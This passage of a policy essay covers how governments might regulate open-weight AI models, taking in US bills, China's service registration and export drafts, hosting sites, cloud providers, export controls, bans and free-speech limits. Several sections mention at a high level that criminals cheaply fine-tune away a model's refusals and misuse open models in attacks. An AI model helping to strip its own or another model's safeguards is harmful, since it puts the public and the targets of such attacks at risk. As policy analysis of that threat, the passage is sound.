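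The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after it appeared in a 269-page discussion draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, quotes another sponsor, Scott Peters, who welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Trahan's revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

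The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress meets in January 2027.

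Hashim and colleagues do not mention a special rule for open weights in any of the three bills. If there is none, the same approval or blocking power would apply to a hosted service and to weights that anyone can download and keep.

#### One decision, with no second chance

Requiring approval before release has an advantage for open models because the developer still has the only copy of the weights at that point, so a refusal can prevent all later misuse of them.

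Approval of published weights would also be final. The regulator would have to be right about everything people might do with them for years, so it would probably refuse some open releases that it would allow as hosted services.

Lawmakers would therefore need to decide what an approval covers. Our developer might get permission for its three-week preview because of its filters and account checks. If the same permission covered publishing the weights, it would depend on safeguards that would disappear once the weights were published. Publishing the weights should require a separate approval with its own tests.

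Requiring approval for every fine-tuned copy of a model would be impractical, since people constantly upload new ones and most are harmless. But exempting all of them would let someone remove an approved model's refusals and publish the result. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing what the original can do without refusals before approving it, because the regulator would then already know most of what a stripped copy could do. It could also require a new approval from anyone who adds substantial capability.

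#### Developers in other countries

An American approval requirement would have the least effect on the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, who can publish them without the Commerce Department's permission. Congress could punish American companies for hosting an unapproved model, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

American publishers would then have a fair complaint. If our developer waited three months for a decision and a Chinese rival published a comparable model in the second month, the developer would lose customers and the delay would not keep the capability from anyone. American approval rules should therefore concentrate on models that are clearly better than anything already downloadable, because refusing or delaying those would have a real effect.

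#### Liability and limits on development

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule works well when a hosted agent deletes someone else's files. With a downloaded copy, the developer could argue that the user's fine-tuning or software caused the mistake, and a court would need to compare the copy with the original. Liability for unintended actions may not cover the hospital attack, since the model did what the gang wanted.

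The bill's limits on development would work equally well for open and closed models because they apply while the model is still inside the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Open models can change a lot in 18 months. In June 2025, OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss, and by December 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. A halting order during the delay could stop an official release only if the Secretary knew enough about the model to act before the weights were released.

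### Registration of public services in China

China has binding rules for generative AI, but they apply mainly to services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists them beside earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes. All three have "services" in their titles.

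The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

A provider of a service to the public must use lawful training data, protect users' information and take responsibility for the content its service produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If users break the law, it must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, and keep records. A provider can do most of this only if it hosts the model.

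#### How registration works

In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file its details with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process, according to lists published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Many of the forbidden topics are political, but others include discrimination and commercial wrongdoing.

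The same document called for providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one that had already been filed. This gave Chinese developers a reason to file even if they mainly wanted others to build on their weights, and made it risky to base a public chatbot on an unfiled foreign open model.

#### A developer that only publishes weights

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights but offers no app, website or API. The weights produce no text until somebody runs them. On the most natural reading, the laboratory is developing the technology without offering a service to the public, so the measures do not apply to it. The same is true of our American developer if Chinese users download its model.

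The first company in China that puts the model into a public chatbot becomes a provider. It must file the service, answer for its content and correct the model when something goes wrong. Because the company has the weights, it can retrain the model itself. But its duties concern only its own service, and the measures do not require the laboratory to help.

This leaves out private use in China and all use abroad. A bank that runs the model only for its own staff is exempt. So is a criminal who runs it at home, although other Chinese laws prohibit what the criminal does with it. If the hospital in the earlier example were in Europe, the measures would not have required the laboratory to consider the attack before publishing.

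The gap is smaller in practice than in law. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all host their models in China, so they have to train them to be acceptable to the regulator, and some effects of that training remain in the published weights. The training has limited use for safety outside China, because many of the resulting refusals concern Chinese politics rather than hacking or weapons.

#### What the safety framework says about open models

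China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the same standards committee helped publish in September 2025, pays more attention to open models. It warns that flaws in an open-source foundation model can spread to products built on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train harmful versions.

European and American officials worry about the same risks. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require a developer to test a model before publishing it or to withhold one that fails, and neither do Chinese companies' own safety commitments. The framework also does not call for an end to open releases.

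#### How to read Xi Jinping's speech

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers read too much into this one line when they took it as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks.

Xi went on in the same speech to discuss risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster adds that the phrase about openness comes from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. The 2023 measures commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster thinks officials want both and have not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

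The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by less formal means. Webster infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have also benefited China by spreading its technology around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and putting pressure on American companies' prices. They suit developers that lack the chips to serve many users and train their next model at the same time.

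Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will end this policy. Dissidents could run an uncensored model, but the best ones need very expensive hardware, and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach other people. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change the policy.

His reading fits what has happened since he wrote in August. In November, the government did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the model's skill at hacking. Either officials still thought the risk acceptable or they had not found a way to judge it. The supply of strong open models therefore depends partly on a policy that Beijing could reverse quickly, without passing a new law.

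### When each approach takes effect

The approaches differ most in when they act, and for open weights the timing matters more than the severity of the rules.

| Moment | Rules that act then | What they can do about an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Training | State safety frameworks and internal-use summaries; SB 1047's protocol and shutdown duties (vetoed); the SAFE AI Act's limits on development (proposed) | Influence the model while nobody else has it |
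| Release | State transparency reports; approval or blocking under the federal bills (proposed) | Reports inform the public; a refusal keeps the weights private |
| Public service | China's assessment and filing rules | Control companies that host the model for the Chinese public |
| Harm | State incident reports; liability under the SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Reveal some failures and compensate some victims, without recovering any copies |

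Rules that apply during training treat open and closed models alike, because every model is closed at that stage. But nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so a regulator could slow down a harmless project or allow a dangerous one.

Rules on AI services work well where most people use a model through a company that officials can find. China's government can also block foreign services and oversee domestic ones closely, so a democracy that copied its filing system would get less from it. In either case, the rules don't reach copies of a model that people run privately.

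Release is the best moment to act on open weights, because testers can measure the finished model and the developer can still withhold it. The state laws already require a report at that point but give nobody time to use it. A modest improvement would be to make large developers publish the report, including tests of retrained versions, 30 days before they publish the weights. Outside experts could then look for mistakes, and hospitals and software companies could start preparing. This would not need a licensing system, and most releases could go ahead on schedule. But officials would still need the power to stop a release if the report revealed an unacceptable danger, and no American state has given them that power.

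## Rules for hosts, cloud providers and exports

A rule about releasing models works only if the developer obeys it. A start-up in Beijing may have no office, assets or representative in the country whose rule it breaks, and once it has published the weights, ordering it to stop has little effect. Regulators can instead target the companies that help get models to users, such as the website that stores the files and the cloud company that rents out chips to run them. They can also try to control exports.

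Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control, and recommends governing "through layers", including the layer where companies run models for customers.

### Model-hosting sites

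Hugging Face can delete a model's page, block downloads, or limit them to users who identify themselves and accept conditions. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on millions of posts from an abusive message board. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site where users upload models is a hosting service. It is not liable for illegal files that users upload if it doesn't know about them, or if it acts quickly once it does. It must let the public report illegal content, explain removals to the uploader, and tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Courts and regulators can order it to act against specific illegal items, but no government may make it monitor everything users upload.

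A hosting service based outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative there if it serves EU users. Officials may therefore have a contact for the website even when the open-source exemption leaves them without one for the model.

These duties apply to illegal content, but a dangerous model is often legal. The AI Act does not forbid publishing a general-purpose model with its refusals removed, so a complaint about a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro altered in this way would probably not oblige Hugging Face to act. The site could still remove the copy under its own terms, which can be stricter than the law.

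Hugging Face also has far too many models to check by hand. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) puts the number derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone at over 100,000. A site can recognise exact copies of a banned file by computing a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every number in the file. But changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and so does the routine step of compressing the model into a smaller format. To find altered copies, the site has to compare the weights themselves, which is slower and less certain.

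#### Mirrors and peer-to-peer copies

A model removed from Hugging Face may still be available on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China. It may also be on BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off. In early 2023 Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted a torrent of the weights. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but the torrent kept working. Mistral released its own first model by torrent that September, announcing it with little more than the link.

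Removal probably has more effect on very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the file is 1.4 terabytes and takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Strangers also have to keep sharing the whole file. A model small enough for a laptop downloads in minutes, and thousands of people may have a copy.

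EU lawmakers could require hosting sites to remove only those versions of systemic-risk models that have had their safeguards stripped out and that the AI Office has identified. This would inconvenience very few legitimate users if security researchers could still get access. It would not stop a determined criminal, but it would make these versions harder for everyone else to get by removing the most convenient copies.

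### Cloud providers

Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models. Kimi K3's compressed weights would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes more memory, so a user might want 16. Buying them would cost several hundred thousand dollars, while renting them for a weekend would cost about $1,500 at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed earlier.

What a cloud company can see depends on what it rents out. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes "managed inference providers", which run a model on their own machines so that customers don't have to. Together AI and Fireworks work this way. Like any host, they can monitor requests and close accounts.

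A company that rents out bare chips sees much less. The customer installs the software, and the provider normally knows only who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It could check customers' identities, as banks do, which would catch some stolen payment cards and companies under sanctions, and give the police a name to start from after an attack. These checks would not identify the gang during its attack on the hospital, because a start-up testing a chatbot could just as easily rent 16 chips for a weekend.

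In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities. The reporting requirement would cover the training of large models, so it would miss both a criminal who only runs a finished model and one who spends $1,400 removing its refusals.

Smaller models don't need the cloud. Hedlin notes that some open models run on a personal device, and even Muse Spark Open fits on two expensive desktops. Criminals can also use stolen cloud accounts or a provider in a country without checks.

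Managed providers are the better target for regulation. There are relatively few of them, they already see the requests, and a duty to detect obvious abuse would cost them little compared with what they spend on chips. The duty should apply to all of them at once, because they compete on price and a provider that took on the expense alone would lose customers to the others. Customers would give up some privacy, but those with confidential data could still run the model themselves.

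### American export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require an export licence to send certain goods, software and technology to particular countries or people. The regulations generally exclude "published" technology and software, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it, so an American developer can normally upload weights to Hugging Face without an export licence, even if someone in Beijing then downloads them. A model whose own licence forbids redistribution might not count as published.

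#### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration introduced the first export controls on model weights in January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not export these weights to countries including China and Russia. In other countries, only companies headquartered in a group of trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

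The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Each strong open release could therefore have freed some closed models from the controls, much as such releases free some developers from the Code's duty to protect their weights.

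A licence requirement for files that anyone can already download would have achieved nothing, though *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS is not enforcing the control on weights, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* in Tech Policy Press.

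#### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

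The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS was treating access to a model as an export, although the weights did not move. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran every copy. A similar letter to Meta about Muse Spark Open would not have affected the downloaded copies.

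#### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place a technology has to pass through where a government can watch it. Published weights no longer have one, since anyone with a copy can make another.

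R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can track goods by serial number. The order to Anthropic suggests that this claim is too strong, because a hosted model also has a chokepoint. However, the government used it clumsily and cut off Americans as well.

Chips are physical, and developers need them to train the next model, so controlling chips can slow future open releases but doesn't affect models already released. An article in Lawfare calls even the chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening. It adds that the Chinese open-weight share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This does not prove that the controls failed, since the gap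 might have narrowed faster without them.

Export rules could now restrict an open model only before it is published. Congress or BIS could narrow the exclusion for published material so that American developers needed a licence to upload the most capable models. In practice, export officials would decide whether those models could be released. Just Security has published a good objection to controls on open models: developers would have to check who each user was. That would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

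#### Blacklisting Chinese developers

The government can also act against foreign developers. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Trump administration seemed certain in July 2026 to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Anyone supplying controlled American goods or technology to an organisation on the list needs a licence.

SiliconANGLE reports that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively stop American companies from using their models without a licence. That seems doubtful, because the list restricts what people send to a company rather than what they get from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face's staff used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack in July. Listing a developer could still make cautious companies avoid its models.

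Treasury sanctions would go further, since they can prohibit almost any dealing with a company. But a 1988 law protects trade in "informational materials" from many sanctions, and a court might have to decide whether model weights qualify.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not to access through websites, apps or APIs. The proposal is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted hosted access. DeepSeek could keep selling hosted access to foreigners, while Beijing would gain more oversight of companies installing restricted models on computers abroad.

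The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The mention of licensing suggests that a developer might need permission before first publishing a model that contains restricted technology. If so, China could legally stop an open release before anyone other than the developer had a copy.

The draft would completely ban some exports, including the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper says companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. Public consultation closed on 15 November. The effect on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro will depend largely on how the final text defines restricted technology and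 whether officials normally grant the licences.

### What a ban would involve

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* discusses reports that the American government was considering trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models in July 2026. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend on which activity the law prohibits.

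| Banned activity | Who would mostly obey | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Domestic developers, such as Meta and Reflection AI in the United States | Foreign releases |
| Distributing the files | Hugging Face and large cloud companies | Torrents and foreign mirrors |
| Commercial use | Banks, hospitals, software companies | Private and criminal use |
| Possession | People who would obey the other bans anyway | Copies that the police never find |

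A ban on publishing is the easiest to enforce and would prevent future American releases, but the best open models are Chinese. Only a ban on possession would cover the gang's copy, and to enforce it the police would have to search private computers for files that look like any other data. Businesses that use open models to save money or protect confidential records would bear most of the burden of any of these bans.

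An Atlantic Council article warns that barring Americans from Chinese open models could weaken competition in the United States, where start-ups and researchers regularly use them. Its advice is to "regulate conduct, not code". That is sensible for fraud, but punishment after a biological attack would come too late.

A letter against prohibition published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Microsoft, Nvidia and Dell, which backed the campaign, can all earn money when other companies run open models. Closed developers have interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, who fear that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic's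 chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has never advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Tech Policy Press has published a more useful position that opposes a ban but would not exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. Under this approach, a government could stop the few releases that fail a serious test and leave the rest alone.

### Whether weights are speech

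An American ban or licensing system would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did, even if this limited what its publishers could express.

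Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which people write and others can read. A training program produces weights, and nobody can read an argument in them. The blogger Alec Muffett dismissed an article that denied any general right to distribute weights, joking that people would be printing them on T-shirts by 2026. Campaigners did print encryption code on T-shirts in the 1990s, but that code was a few lines long.

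The argument for treating weights as protected expression is that they exist to produce language, and that developers make expressive choices when they decide how a model should answer. Researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can check their work. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to find strong test cases for protecting the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI as expression. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) is about whether weights qualify.

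Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is good advice even if the courts decide that weights are not speech. If a system lacked these protections, courts could strike it down years after companies had started to rely on it, and officials could use it to block models whose political answers they disliked.

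The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court held that the censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that the film's distributor must be able to get a prompt court ruling. An approval system like those in the federal bills could follow the same pattern. Officials would have a fixed number of days to test a model, and would have to show a judge that it gave dangerous help with weapons or hacking. But the court might need to see the dangerous test results, so it would have to hear part of the case in secret.

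### Proposals to support open models

Some critics of restrictions want the government to encourage safer open models instead.

#### A safe harbour in exchange for releases

Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving this protection only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations. Laboratories that didn't want to publish could decline the protection.

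The schedule would help businesses plan, since American developers now release open models only occasionally and voluntarily. The evaluations could also put open models under better public scrutiny than most American developers now face.

The strongest objection to the bargain is that it makes useful cooperation depend on a separate decision about whether to release weights. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from joint safety testing even when the testing would clearly be beneficial. If so, Congress should want every laboratory to take part, including one that considers its own weights too dangerous to publish. A release schedule also puts pressure on evaluators, because failing a model would delay customers and put the laboratory in breach of its plan. Congress could reduce both problems by protecting joint safety work unconditionally and requiring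 release only in return for protecting broader cooperation, such as joint action against distillation.

#### Paying for safer American models

Hedlin wants the United States to lead in open models and make them safer. He proposes that the government promise to pay developers whose models meet set criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks the sum would have to be tens of billions of dollars, because investors are wary of companies that give their main product away.

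He also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open models when they need to customise or host a model themselves. The leading closed laboratories could sell distillation rights, which would let open developers legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. Participation would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted the money would have to meet the safety criteria. Hedlin also expects the policy to help with diplomacy, since China may distrust an American proposal for joint rules on open models if the United States has no comparable models that the rules would cover.

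The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write the safety criteria. Özcan warns in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without substantial progress on standards, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Even the training-data filtering tested in *Deep Ignorance* took few resources to attack. If the government paid mainly for performance, it would be buying more capable models that criminals could also use. It should first fund safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and pay for a frontier model only after independent attackers have tried and failed to remove its safeguards.

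#### National independence

Other governments have their own reason to oppose restrictions, because many of the AI projects they back depend on open weights that somebody else published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index, compiled with experts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 23 start from an existing open-weight model, including four that also train from scratch. The other 17 only train from scratch.

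Such projects need developers to publish weights under terms that let a government keep, change and run them without asking permission. They also need new versions, because a base model soon falls behind newer ones. Developers have no legal duty to meet these needs, so they can stop publishing whenever they like, or their own government can make them stop. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raises this possibility after Beijing's draft export controls, which CNAS considers a potential shift in China's policy.

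The strongest objection is that open models may not make a country independent. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically exchange one dependency for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach of giving away the weights and selling the technology around them to Huawei's approach in telecoms. A country that runs a Chinese model on a Chinese cloud can lose the service as easily as a customer of an American company can.

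A country that runs the model on its own computers is in a stronger position. If China stopped open releases, the national projects built on Qwen could continue with the weights they have, but they would have to pay for further training themselves or switch to another base model, such as one from Mistral or Meta, and repeat much of their fine-tuning.
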